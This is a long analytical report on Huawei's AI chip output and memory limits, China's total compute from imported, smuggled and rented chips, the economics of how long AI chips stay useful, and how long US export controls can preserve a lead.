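Slow memory does the least harm in prefill, the stage when a model reads the prompt, so Huawei sells the 950PR for that stage and saves its HBM for the 950DT. This gets more useful work out of a limited HBM supply, but only if customers have enough of both chips, because the 950PR reads prompts quickly but generates answers slowly.

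### SemiAnalysis's forecast and what followed

In September 2025 Patel and colleagues predicted a severe shortage. Until then, Huawei had avoided a shortage by using foreign parts. According to SemiAnalysis, it had obtained more than 2.9 million logic dies from TSMC through a shell company, enough for 800,000 of its older 910Bs, which use one die each, and 1.05 million 910Cs, which use two. Samsung had directly supplied 11.4 million of the stockpiled HBM stacks, 7 million of them in the month between when the controls were announced and when they took effect.

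Patel and colleagues expected Huawei to ship 805,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and to use up the TSMC dies by about mid-2026. SMIC would be able to replace those dies by then, but foreign HBM would run out by the end of 2025. CXMT would make only about 2 million HBM stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. They wrote that Huawei could not make even a million chips that year without more foreign HBM.

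The 2025 figure agrees with Epoch AI's later estimate of 800,000. For 2026, the forecast was about right on Chinese HBM, which Epoch AI expects to supply 240,000 chips, but much too low on the total. The foreign stockpile lasted longer than forecast, and Huawei built half of its 2026 production around the 950PR, which uses slower memory. Patel and colleagues had mentioned slower memory as an option but dismissed it as unsuitable for leading language models and large-scale use.

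Epoch AI took its wafer figures from SemiAnalysis, so their agreement on Chinese HBM is weaker confirmation than two independent estimates would provide. Nobody outside the companies has counted the finished chips.

Patel and colleagues also estimated that Huawei could make over 5 million 910Cs in 2026 if it had enough memory. At 0.79 H100-equivalents each, those chips would equal about 4 million H100s, or 17% of Nvidia's output. The memory shortage therefore explains most of Huawei's shortfall in units, but even if Huawei had unlimited memory, Nvidia would still produce nearly six times as much computing power.

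### When chip performance becomes the tighter limit

The stockpile will not last beyond 2026, so Epoch AI also calculated what Huawei could make with Chinese HBM alone. It split the gap between Huawei and Nvidia into two factors, how much usable HBM each company has and how much computing each gets per gigabyte.

| Nvidia's advantage over Huawei | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73× | 11× |
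| Computing rate per gigabyte | 2.7× | 9× |
| Total computing output | nearly 200× | about 100× |
| Memory bandwidth per gigabyte | 0.96× | 2.9× |
| Total memory bandwidth | 71× | 32× |

The 2026 gap is nearly 200-fold here, rather than 26-fold, because this comparison leaves out the 950PR and all chips with foreign HBM. By 2028 CXMT will have expanded and will waste less memory, so Huawei's memory supply will grow much faster than Nvidia's. Huawei's output from Chinese HBM would reach about 1 million H100-equivalents, but Nvidia's would approach 100 million because each of its chips will do far more arithmetic with the memory it has.

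The shift is partly Nvidia's own choice. Early reports said its 2028 chip, the Rubin Ultra, would have 1 TB of memory, but more recent ones mention versions with as little as 192 GB because memory is scarce and expensive. Epoch AI assumes 256 GB. If Nvidia went back to 1 TB, its advantage per gigabyte would fall to little more than twofold, and it could build only a quarter as many chips from the same memory supply. The total gap would then be around 25-fold in 2028.

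Huawei could also put less memory in each chip, but the supply of SMIC's wafers could then limit production. Huawei's latest roadmap may not add much to its total output in H100-equivalents either, because the 960PR's doubled computing rate applies to 4-bit arithmetic, while H100-equivalents are based on 8-bit arithmetic.

Even smuggling on a huge scale would not close Huawei's gap with Nvidia. Epoch AI considered a case in which Huawei smuggles ten times as much HBM in 2028 as it gets from Chinese makers, which would cost over $40 billion at $15 a gigabyte. Huawei's output would rise from just under 1 million H100-equivalents to about 11 million, still only 11% of Nvidia's. Epoch AI calls smuggling on that scale implausible. Smaller amounts would still matter to Huawei, since smuggled memory equal to its domestic supply would double its output.

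The outlook for 2030 is better for China, though much less certain. In an optimistic case, Chinese memory makers devote 18 times as many wafers to HBM as at the end of 2026, and Huawei makes 12 million to 18 million H100-equivalents. That would be at least 12 times Huawei's 2028 output but only 12% to 18% of Nvidia's 2028 output. The calculation uses assumed performance and memory figures for the Ascend 980, a chip for which Huawei has published no specifications.

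### Everything else China can use

Huawei's output is a poor measure of the computing available to Chinese AI companies, because they also buy, smuggle and rent Nvidia chips. In April 2026, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* added up the installed base from all these sources, rather than a single year's production.

| Source | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
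| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chinese chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

For comparison, the leading chip designers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide, so China had access to about 14% of the total. That share is much larger than Huawei's output, which was 4% of Nvidia's, would suggest, but two thirds of China's computing power came from foreign chips.

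Huawei supplied about 700,000 of the 904,000 Chinese H100-equivalents. The other designers sell many chips, but their chips are weak. Alibaba's T-Head had sold about 470,000, equivalent to 70,500 H100s, and Cambricon's 170,000 were equivalent to 44,000. Nearly half of the legal imports were H20s, which Nvidia cut down for the Chinese market. Buyers got about 1.5 million of them, equivalent to only 224,000 H100s in arithmetic speed, though the H20's high memory bandwidth arguably makes it better than an H100 at running models.

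A companion article for ChinaTalk also arrived at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, working from demand. It estimated that China's AI services and model training needed at least 558,000 H100-equivalents, then assumed that the whole fleet was only 20% busy. Assuming 40% would have given 1.4 million, so the match only mildly supports the total.

Renting is the largest category and the least visible. American cloud companies would not tell ChinaTalk how much of their capacity serves Chinese firms. Patel and colleagues reported that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had trained its Seed models on a cloud in the United States. ChinaTalk doubted that Chinese companies could use the rented chips for large-scale training, because of long-distance communication delays, but the heavy data traffic during training is between chips in the same data centre.

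The expected sources of China's computing power have changed since the start of 2026. In an early forecast, China would acquire the equivalent of about 320,000 Nvidia B300s that year, excluding rented chips, or 800,000 H100-equivalents at 2.5 per B300. Legally imported H200s would supply about 60% of this and Huawei's Ascends about 25%. But in April, ChinaTalk reported that the H200 orders were still in regulatory limbo. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's 2026 output will be more than four times the 200,000 H100-equivalents that the forecast implied for Ascends.

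Renting was also growing quickly. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) reported in October that foreign clouds would give China the equivalent of 1 million H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. A month later, the US government moved against both smuggled and rented chips (Parekh, *AI*, 2026). If the new limits hold, Chinese companies will depend on Huawei's production much sooner than they had planned.

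### Huawei's data centre at Horinger

Satellite images offer a check on these estimates. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. They identified the rooftop cooling equipment and estimated how much heat it could remove, and from that how much power the computers inside could use. Moving fans and water vapour above the cooling towers indicated which buildings were running. They then estimated which chips were inside from Huawei's chip sales, allowing four months for installation.

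The result was about 105,000 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs, together equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre, has about 14 times as much computing capacity as Horinger. Cottier and Bye thought only two of the other Chinese sites they reviewed were likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

This comparison covers single sites, and China may spread its chips more widely than American companies do. Even so, training one very large model requires many chips in one place or fast links between places. Power does not seem to be the obstacle at Horinger. Cottier and Bye estimate that its four completed AI buildings could supply 286 MW to computers, while Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts the power in use at 170 MW. Epoch AI expects the site to grow to 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, partly through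 a new building for Ascend 950s.

Almost all the chips now at Horinger, one of China's largest AI data centres, are probably Huawei 910Cs. A teardown of that model found logic dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung or SK Hynix, so much of the data centre's computing power may come from foreign components that Huawei can no longer buy.

### DeepSeek on Ascend

On December 1, 2026, DeepSeek published the software it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on the Ascend 950DT, along with two hours of operating data. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that the system already handles substantial customer traffic. The average request contained about 98,000 tokens. The typical user waited 277 milliseconds for the first token of the answer and then received about 138 tokens a second, which is far faster than people read.

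Reusing earlier work explains much of the short wait. According to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek开源昇腾推理代码* (2026), the system had already processed 97.2% of the input and stored the results, as happens when a user continues a long conversation, so only about 2,800 tokens per request were new. At full load, each chip handled 26,000 new tokens a second, or 930,000 including the stored ones. DeepSeek put the revenue at 118 yuan (about $17) per chip per hour, even at its off-peak prices. At that rate, a $20,000 chip would bring in revenue equal to its purchase price in about seven weeks, before accounting for electricity, servers, networking and idle time.

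These figures show that Ascend chips can run a current model commercially. They don't show how much better Nvidia's chips would do, because the published data cover only Huawei's, although DeepSeek's software also supports Nvidia's Blackwell chips. In a leaked transcript, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly said that the company had an allocation of about 16,000 Huawei accelerators, equivalent to about 4,000 of Nvidia's B-series GPUs, according to Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*. That rough four-to-one ratio is close to what the specifications imply.

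Training a new model is harder, because thousands of chips must work in step for weeks. DeepSeek had failed to train R2 on Ascends, and in June 2026 Feng (2026), in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*, still described Chinese chipmakers as struggling with training. There had been some progress by then. James (2026), in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*, reported that a cluster of 1,000 910Cs had adjusted all of that model's parameters. But this was post-training, which refines a finished model and takes much less computing than creating one.

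DeepSeek reportedly plans to train its next model, V5, on Huawei's Ascend chips. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) attributes the plan to industry sources quoted in a Chinese financial newspaper. Li (2026), in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*, adds that the Ascend 950 would be the main training chip. Shan and Patel think Huawei's software is mature enough for DeepSeek to rely mainly on it by 2028 or even 2027. A successful V5 would be the first strong evidence that a leading Chinese lab can create a new model without Nvidia.

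DeepSeek will also need far more chips than Liang's 16,000. It plans to install 160,000 Huawei 950DTs in Inner Mongolia, which is half of the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026 and two thirds of those with Chinese HBM. On paper, they would give DeepSeek about as much computing power as Horinger has now.

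## How long existing AI chips stay competitive

Huawei's limited output makes the Nvidia chips that China already has more valuable. Chinese companies own imported chips equivalent to about 900,000 H100s, roughly as much computing power as Huawei will add in 2026. How long such chips last can mean three different things:

- **Physical life** ends when the chip fails.
- **Economic life** ends when running the chip no longer pays.
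- **Competitive life** ends when its owner can no longer match rivals who have newer chips, or more of them.

A chip can remain profitable to run for years after it stops being competitive. Slower transistor scaling could extend both the time a chip stays competitive and the time it stays profitable, but it doesn't affect how long the chip physically lasts.

### Failures

Chip owners rarely publish failure rates, so the evidence on physical life is mostly anecdotal. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors in November 2025 that GPUs "shipped six years ago are still running at full utilization today", according to *The big wrinkle in the multitrillion-dollar AI buildout* (2025). MBI Deep Dives' *The Shape of Compute Curve* quotes an executive whose cloud business still uses GPUs it has fully written off. Both have an interest in chips lasting a long time, and neither gave the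 share that had failed. Mihir Kshirsagar of Princeton University argued in Hürriyet Daily News' *AI's $400 bln problem* that wear and tear, combined with obsolescence, makes a six-year life hard to sustain. But failures would have to be very common to matter much on their own. If 10% of the surviving chips failed each year, 53% of the original chips would still work after six years.

Reliability problems in new systems can also keep old chips in use. *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (Patel and Nishball, August 2025) reported that nobody had yet completed a large training run on Nvidia's GB200 racks. The copper connections between the chips kept failing, and operators lacked good tools for finding the faults.

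### When running an old chip stops paying

The owner of an old chip has already paid for it, so only its running cost counts. A new chip has to earn back its purchase price as well. If the owner has enough power and space for both, the old chip should go when

running cost of old chip / its output > full cost of new chip / its output

In other words, the new chip must be faster by more than the ratio of its full cost to the old chip's running cost.

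An H100 draws 700 watts. A data centre draws about twice the rated power of its chips, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, so each H100 accounts for about 1.4 kW. At the average American industrial price of 9.2 cents per kilowatt-hour, that electricity costs about 13 cents an hour. Owners who rent data-centre space pay more. Wing's *How Much Does an NVIDIA NVL72 Cost?* puts the operating bill for a rack of 72 GPUs at up to $410,000 a year, or 65 cents per GPU-hour. The GB200 GPUs in that rack draw 1,200 watts each, so if the bill is scaled by power, an H100 would cost about 38 cents an hour to run.

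For the new chips, *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72?* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) estimates full ownership costs, including hardware, electricity and the data centre. The last column below compares each chip's on-paper 4-bit rate with the H100's 8-bit rate, since 8 bits is the shortest floating-point format it supports.

| New chip | Full cost per hour | Speed-up needed if the H100 costs $0.13 an hour | Speed-up needed if it costs $0.38 | On-paper speed-up |
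|---|---|---|---|---|
| GB200 | $1.84 | 14 | 4.9 | about 5 |
| GB300 | $2.36 | 18 | 6.2 | 6.75 |
| Rubin | $3.57 | 28 | 9.4 | 17.5 |

An owner who pays only for electricity should therefore keep an H100 even when Rubin is available, while one who rents space should replace it with Rubin, provided the models run well at 4 bits. At 8 bits the GB300 is only 2.25 times as fast as the H100, far below either threshold.

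The A100, released in 2020, is closer to being worth replacing. It draws 400 watts, so its share of the same bill would be about 22 cents an hour. A GB200 would have to be 8.5 times as fast to justify replacing it, and at 16-bit precision it is about 8 times as fast.

On some real jobs the H100 does much worse than its specifications imply. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 · Performance per Dollar* compares the full cost of running a large language model on H100s and on newer GB200s. When each user receives 54 tokens a second, a million tokens cost 59 cents on H100s and 8.2 cents on GB200s. Electricity is about 11% of the H100's full cost, or 6.5 cents per million tokens, so running an H100 is slightly cheaper than the GB200's full cost if the owner pays only for electricity. At 100 tokens a second per user, electricity alone costs 24 cents per million tokens on H100s, more than twice the GB200's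 full cost of 11 cents.

This model suits the H100 poorly because it doesn't fit in one server. At 8 bits each, its 671 billion parameters take up 671 GB, slightly more than the 640 GB of memory in a server with eight H100s. The model therefore has to run across several servers with slow links between them, while a GB200 rack connects 72 chips at full speed. The H100 compares better on smaller models and on some training. Its software has also improved. Patel and Nishball found that this alone made 128 H100s train a GPT-3-sized model 57% faster at 16 bits in December 2024 than in January 2024.

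### Sites that are short of power

A data centre that has reached its power limit can install a new chip only by removing old ones. Running an H100 there therefore also costs the operator the profit that a newer chip could have made with the same power.

Suppose customers pay *p* for the work that an H100 does in an hour. Let *c* be the H100's running cost, *C* the new chip's full cost and *k* the ratio of the new chip's power to the old one's. The two chips earn the same profit per kilowatt when the new one is faster by

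(*C* + *k* × (*p* − *c*)) / *p*

In October 2026 customers were paying $2.74 an hour for an H100, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). For a GB200, *k* is 1,200 / 700, or 1.7, so the speed-up needed is (1.84 + 1.7 × 2.36) / 2.74, or about 2.1, compared with 4.9 without the power limit. The GB200 is about 2.5 times as fast as the H100 at 16 bits, which is above 2.1 but below 4.9, so it should replace the H100 only at sites without spare power. A site with 100 MW could run about 71,000 H100s, or 42,000 GB200s that do the work of 104,000 H100s.

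A higher price of computing also has opposite effects, keeping old chips running where chips are scarce and pushing them out where power is scarce. If *p* falls to the H100's running cost, the formula gives 4.9 again, because the power an old chip uses isn't valuable if the chip makes no profit. As *p* rises, the speed-up needed falls towards 1.7, the ratio of the chips' power. Refitting a building for denser racks and liquid cooling would raise the speed-up needed somewhat.

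Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the performance of Nvidia's GPUs grew faster per watt than per dollar, so a shortage of power should keep shortening the economic lives of existing chips. Rubin's advantage depends on the speed that customers want. According to Ibarra and colleagues, it does about 2 times as much work per megawatt as the GB300 at up to 100 tokens a second per user, about 4 times as much near 200 and 5.4 times as much at 300, a speed that the GB300 can barely reach. The Rubin results come from tests that the cloud company CoreWeave ran on a pre-production rack. Nvidia promotes a 10-fold advantage at 150 tokens a second, but that is over a GB200 running 2025 software.

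### The depreciation dispute

Companies spread the price of a chip over its expected useful life when they calculate profits. A $30,000 chip costs $5,000 a year over six years but $10,000 a year over three, so assuming a longer life raises profits now. Google and Microsoft have lengthened the assumed life from three years to six, and Meta from three to five and a half, according to CO/AI. Amazon cut it from six years to five for part of its fleet in January 2025, according to IntuitionLabs.

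Michael Burry, the investor who predicted the 2008 housing collapse, called the long depreciation schedules fraud. Fortune (2025) reported his estimate that large technology companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Blockworks' *The useful lives of machines* reported that he expected the chips to be obsolete in two or three years.

DSHR's Blog (2025) describes a precedent in Bitcoin mining. Miners wrote off their machines over five years, although more efficient models made them uneconomical after about 16 months. The comparison with AI chips is limited because Bitcoin issues a fixed number of new coins however many machines compete for them, so each new machine reduces the income of the old ones. AI revenue can grow with the number of chips, as it did in 2026.

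Kshirsagar's *AI Chip Lifespans* (Princeton CITP, 2025) made the most careful case that AI chips have short useful lives. Nvidia had argued that old training chips can be reused to run models for other customers. Kshirsagar replied that there were too few of these customers to absorb the supply, and that most companies rent computing instead of buying used hardware. Each new generation would also push down rents for older chips. H100 rents had already fallen from over $8 an hour to $2.10, and A100 rents to $1.35. Kshirsagar concluded that both now covered only operating cost plus a small margin.

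That conclusion does not fit the cost figures. An H100 costs 13 to 38 cents an hour to run, and its full ownership cost is $1.17 an hour for a large cloud company, according to SemiAnalysis. At a rental price of $2.10 an hour, such an owner was still making a good return. Smaller companies pay more for hardware and loans, but few would have been renting out H100s at a loss.

SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that the price of a one-year H100 contract then rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Some customers renewed two- or three-year-old contracts at the original price, and some signed up for another four years. Used chips also gained value, with the reseller Barkr's like-for-like resale price index 18% higher in March 2026 than in July 2024.

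Demand for AI agents and video generation was one cause, and a memory shortage was another. Contract prices for ordinary server memory were on track to reach about five times their level a year earlier. Server makers raised prices by more than their costs had risen. Some cloud companies delayed or cancelled new clusters, which left more customers competing for the chips already in place. Shortages of HBM and advanced logic also limited the supply of new chips.

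By autumn 2026 the newest chips had pulled far ahead of the rest. Sarı, in *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, tracks the median prices that cloud companies post for GPUs without a long contract:

| Release date of GPU | Hourly price, October 2024 | Hourly price, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 or later | $2.12 | $5.45 |
| 2020 to 2023 | $1.35 | $1.60 |
| Earlier | $1.77 | $1.06 |

The mix of available models changes from month to month, which may explain why the oldest group started out more expensive than the middle one. Still, GPUs from 2020 to 2023 rose 19% in price, even as their price relative to the newest group fell by half. They had plenty of economic life left even though they were becoming less competitive.

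The H100 has therefore already outlived Burry's two to three years. Whether it will last six is still uncertain, because today's rents depend on a shortage. At the end of November a B200 rented for $9.52 an hour, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). At that price, switching from an H100 at $2.74 an hour saves a customer money only if the B200 is more than about 3.5 times as fast. If new chips became plentiful, competition would push the price of an hour of H100 work towards the cost of doing the same work on a new chip. On a GB200 that cost is about 74 cents if the GB200 is 2.5 times as fast as an H100, but only about 16 cents on the DeepSeek model at 54 tokens a second. An H100 could still be run at a profit at 74 cents an hour, but 16 cents would barely cover its electricity.

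### How new production dilutes old chips

How long a chip stays competitive depends on what chips everyone else has. Suppose the total computing power of the chips made each year is *r* times that of the year before, and nobody retires any chips. If this year's output is 1, last year's was 1/*r*, the year before's was 1/*r*², and so on. The earlier years add up to 1/(*r* − 1), and the total including this year is *r*/(*r* − 1). Chips from earlier years therefore provide 1/*r* of all computing power, and chips made at least *m* years ago provide 1/*r*ᵐ.

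| Yearly growth in output (*r*) | Made at least 1 year ago | At least 2 years ago | At least 3 years ago |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33% | 11% | 4% |
| 2.2 | 45% | 21% | 9% |
| 1.7 | 59% | 35% | 20% |
| 1.3 | 77% | 59% | 46% |

Recent growth has been near the top of this table. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the computing power of new chips grew 2.7-fold in 2025 and that the world's stock tripled, to about 20 million H100-equivalents. Chips sold before 2025 therefore made up about a third of the stock by the end of that year.

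A chip generation's share of total computing power can fall even if no chips are retired. Nvidia's A100 generation provided 87% of the computing power of all Nvidia's AI chips at the end of 2022 but only 21% two years later, according to Epoch AI. The generation's total computing power rose slightly over those two years, but that of the H100 generation grew about a hundredfold between early 2023 and the end of 2024.

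Developers stop using a chip for the largest training runs about four years after its release. Epoch AI looked at models that were among the ten largest by training computation when they came out. For the five chip designs since 2017 that developers had apparently stopped using for such models, the median time from the chip's release to the release of the last such model trained on it was 3.9 years, with a range of 2.3 to 4.5. The sample is small, and these times include the weeks or months between the end of a model's training and its release.

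A single data centre that doesn't expand falls behind sooner. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that rate, a data centre that was once the largest and never expanded would have 30% of the capacity of the new largest after one year and 9% after two.

Slower transistor scaling affects *r* only by slowing the growth in chip performance per dollar. Epoch AI estimates that spending by the largest cloud companies grows about 70% a year and that the performance per dollar of AI chips improves about 30% a year, which gives an *r* of about 2.2 (1.7 × 1.3). If chips stopped improving, *r* would still be 1.7, and chips at least three years old would make up only 20% of the stock. Better transistors are also only one source of the 30% improvement, alongside better designs and shorter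 number formats. For *r* to fall to 1.3, growth in spending would have to drop to 30% a year if chips stopped improving, or to zero if they kept improving at today's pace.

Spending could slow that much. Epoch AI calculated in June 2026 that the capital spending of five large American companies was about to exceed the cash their businesses bring in. The companies can borrow to keep increasing their spending for a while, but if AI revenue disappoints, the slowdown in spending would lengthen chips' competitive lives far more than the slowdown in transistor scaling would.

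### American and Chinese stocks

American companies own most of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025, Google had about 5 million H100-equivalents, Meta had 2.3 million, and OpenAI was renting about 1.7 million, up from 400,000 a year earlier. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, OpenAI mostly signs long contracts, so older chips stay in its fleet. But even if OpenAI kept every chip it was renting at the end of 2024, those chips made up less than a quarter of its computing power a year later.

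An older cluster can still be valuable to a leading lab. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 from its rival xAI. Colossus 1 is a data centre from 2024 with about 300,000 H100-equivalents. The deal also covers part of the newer Colossus 2 and costs up to $15 billion a year.

The more slowly output grows, the longer a stock of existing chips protects its owner's lead. If output tripled each year, a rival that started with no chips but matched the leader's new production would have 67% of the leader's total computing power after one year and 96% after three. If output grew only 30% a year, the rival would have 23% and 54%.

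China's stock includes chips that companies bought before each new rule, chips imported under licence and smuggled chips. In May 2025 Tencent's president said the company had enough high-end chips for several more training cycles, according to Gradient Flow's *Why AI Efficiency Outruns Hardware Shortages*. Such stockpiles quickly lose relative value when the frontier is growing fast. Chinese companies own imported chips equal to about 4.6% of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents. If they bought no more and the world's stock kept tripling every year, that share would fall to 0.2% in three years. With 30% annual growth, it would fall to 2.1%.

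Chips in the stockpile will also age at different speeds. The H20 should stay useful for generating answers long after it stops being useful for training, because memory bandwidth improves more slowly than arithmetic speed.

Under the replacement rule, Chinese owners have more reason than American ones to keep old Nvidia chips. Their main legal alternative is Huawei's 950DT, which does about half as much 8-bit arithmetic as an H100. Epoch AI assumes a 950DT costs $20,000, or about 46 cents an hour over five years. Replacing one H100 would take about two of them, at about 90 cents an hour before electricity, while running the H100 costs 38 cents or less at American prices. China also has plenty of power, so few of its data centres have to remove old chips to make room for new ones.

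Black-market prices suggest that Chinese buyers expect restricted Nvidia chips to stay useful for more than two years. Those prices rose to over twice their earlier level between January and June 2026, according to a Financial Times report cited in IntuitionLabs' *Data Center GPU Pricing 2026*. Rents and server prices also rose outside China, so the increase reflects the worldwide shortage as well as the export controls.

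Old chips would matter most if production stopped. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China jointly limit AI training and track all new AI chips. Governments would also have to find existing chips and ban groups of more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored sites. If no new chips were made, hidden chips would not shrink as a share of the total and would lose value only as they failed. They could even become more dangerous, because better algorithms let developers train more capable models with the same amount of computing.

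## How long an export-control lead can last

People who argue over how long export controls can preserve a lead often mean different things by "lead." It can be a time lag, the number of years since the leader first made what the follower makes now. It can be the ratio between the two sides' total computing power. Or it can be an AI task that only one side can do so far, such as training a model of a certain strength. Export controls can preserve one kind of lead while another disappears.

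### Years behind in chips, months behind in models

DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. Two months later, Gregory Allen wrote in CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* that DeepSeek's models were broadly comparable to the best American models of mid-2024. The American lead in model capability was well under a year, although Chinese-made chips were several years behind Nvidia's.

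The explanation is that DeepSeek had used American chips. It reported that training its V3 model took 2.8 million GPU-hours on Nvidia H800s, which Nvidia could legally sell to China until October 2023. According to their specifications, the Huawei chips now at Horinger could do the same amount of arithmetic in about a day and a half. DeepSeek's failure to train R2 on Huawei's Ascend chips shows that chips can perform far below their specifications, but a shortage of raw computing power no longer protects a lead in models of V3's size.

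Better algorithms also shorten a lead in any fixed task. Allen cites an Epoch AI estimate that they make AI training about three times as efficient each year. At that rate, a follower with about one twenty-sixth of the leader's output, as Huawei has relative to Nvidia in 2026, could repeat the leader's work after three years even if its own output never grew. If its output also doubled every year, it would need less than two years. This assumes the follower learns the new methods quickly, as DeepSeek has done so far.

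The leader's methods improve too, and Allen points out that American labs use the efficiency gains to build stronger models. A lead in training the world's best model can therefore last much longer than a lead in any particular task. Many tasks don't need the best model, or even an advanced chip. Harjani notes that, apart from AI, most current military uses rely on older chips that China can already make.

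Allen concluded that controls can slow China but not stop it. He still considered them worthwhile if the United States prevented large-scale smuggling and kept Huawei and SMIC from offering a viable alternative to Nvidia and TSMC, though he expected both to be very difficult. Chris Miller, writing for AI Frontiers in 2025, thought the restrictions had given the United States a commanding lead in parts of the AI competition, but he was unsure it would last. SemiAnalysis said in 2023 that the sanctions had failed, but its view in June 2026 was more mixed. Ahmad and Wagner wrote that the controls had raised the cost of progress without stopping it, and that China was not closing the gap with TSMC. They added that Chinese chips could still matter strategically once they were good enough for phones, networks and running AI models.

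### How the law measures a chip

American rules on finished chips rely mainly on total processing performance (TPP), which is speed multiplied by the length of the numbers, and on performance density:

performance density = TPP / area of the logic dies in mm²

Since October 2023, the rules have restricted sales to China of any data-centre chip that meets one of these tests, although for some of the weaker chips the seller may only have to notify the government:

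| TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | any |
| 2,400 or more | 1.6 or more |
| 1,600 or more | 3.2 or more |

Nvidia designed the H20 to stay under the limits in all three tests. The chip does 296 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 296 × 8, or 2,368, about 1% below the limit of 2,400. Its die measures 814 mm², which gives a performance density of 2.9, about 9% below the limit of 3.2.

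The density tests stop chipmakers from evading the rules by splitting a chip into smaller ones. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800. If Nvidia split its circuits into eight small chips, each would have a TPP of about 1,980, far below the 4,800 threshold, and a customer could connect them again. But each would still have the H100's performance density of 19.4, so the rules would cover it.

The 2022 rules limited link speed instead of density, and Nvidia got around them faster than officials had thought possible. According to CSIS, officials expected Chinese customers to fall back on Nvidia's V100 from 2017, because designing a new chip to fit the rules would normally take years. They did not know that Nvidia builds electrical fuses into its chips to switch off faulty parts. Nvidia blew some of these fuses on finished A100s to slow their links, and almost immediately had a legal product, the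 A800. Officials understood the problem by December 2022 but did not close the loophole until October 2023. Nvidia's sales to China in the year after the 2022 rules exceeded $9 billion, including chips with little use in AI.

### Licences for the H20 and H200

The H20 stayed below the export-control thresholds, but in April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence for the chip because of its memory and link bandwidth. The government reversed course that summer, and Nvidia agreed to hand over 15% of its H20 revenue from China. Chinese regulators then discouraged companies from buying the chip.

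The far stronger H200 went through a similar cycle. ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) reports that President Trump agreed in December 2025 to let approved Chinese customers buy it, with 25% of the proceeds going to the United States. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began reviewing applications for the H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips case by case. The policy applies to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6.5 TB/s.

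Li (2026), in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, described July deliveries as negligible, even though more buyers had licences. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that the head of the department's export-control bureau had pressed staff to approve sales faster. But Beijing was also limiting imports. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported that when Beijing allowed the first deliveries in August, it required buyers to keep most of their chips outside the mainland. The US was understood to allow each company up to 100,000 chips.

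Nvidia stopped shipping US-licensed AI chips to China in November. It had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of the H200's generation there in the quarter to October 25, according to *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Express Tribune. Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, gave no reason for the halt. Reuters had also reported that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval. At an assumed $30,000 a chip, $2.4 billion would pay for only about 80,000 chips, so either Nvidia had not yet booked most of the stored chips as sales or the 600,000 figure is too high.

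Chips also reach China without licences. In June 2026 the United States tried to close a possible loophole by stating that sales to Chinese companies' subsidiaries in third countries, such as Malaysia, need a licence (Taipei Times, *Senators urge US government to close chip loophole*, 2026). Nvidia's Jensen Huang told the Senate on December 3 that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China, but maintained that the company had complied with the rules (Mollman and Feldman, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026).

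### When Chinese chips pass the threshold

A fixed threshold becomes less effective as domestic chips improve, because a ban on buying a chip matters less to someone who can buy a better one at home. Huawei's chips are already well above the 2023 limits, and its planned chips would also exceed the 2026 limit.

| Chip | TPP | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 2024 |
| Huawei 910C | about 12,500 | 2025 |
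| Huawei 950 | 8,000 | 2026 |
| Nvidia H200 | about 15,800 | 2024 |
| Huawei 960DT | 16,000 (planned) | early 2027 |
| Huawei 960PR | about 32,000 (planned) | third quarter of 2027 |

If Huawei keeps to this schedule, it will match the H200 on paper about three years after Nvidia released that chip. By late 2027, a limit of 21,000 would no longer prevent Chinese buyers from getting chips that powerful.

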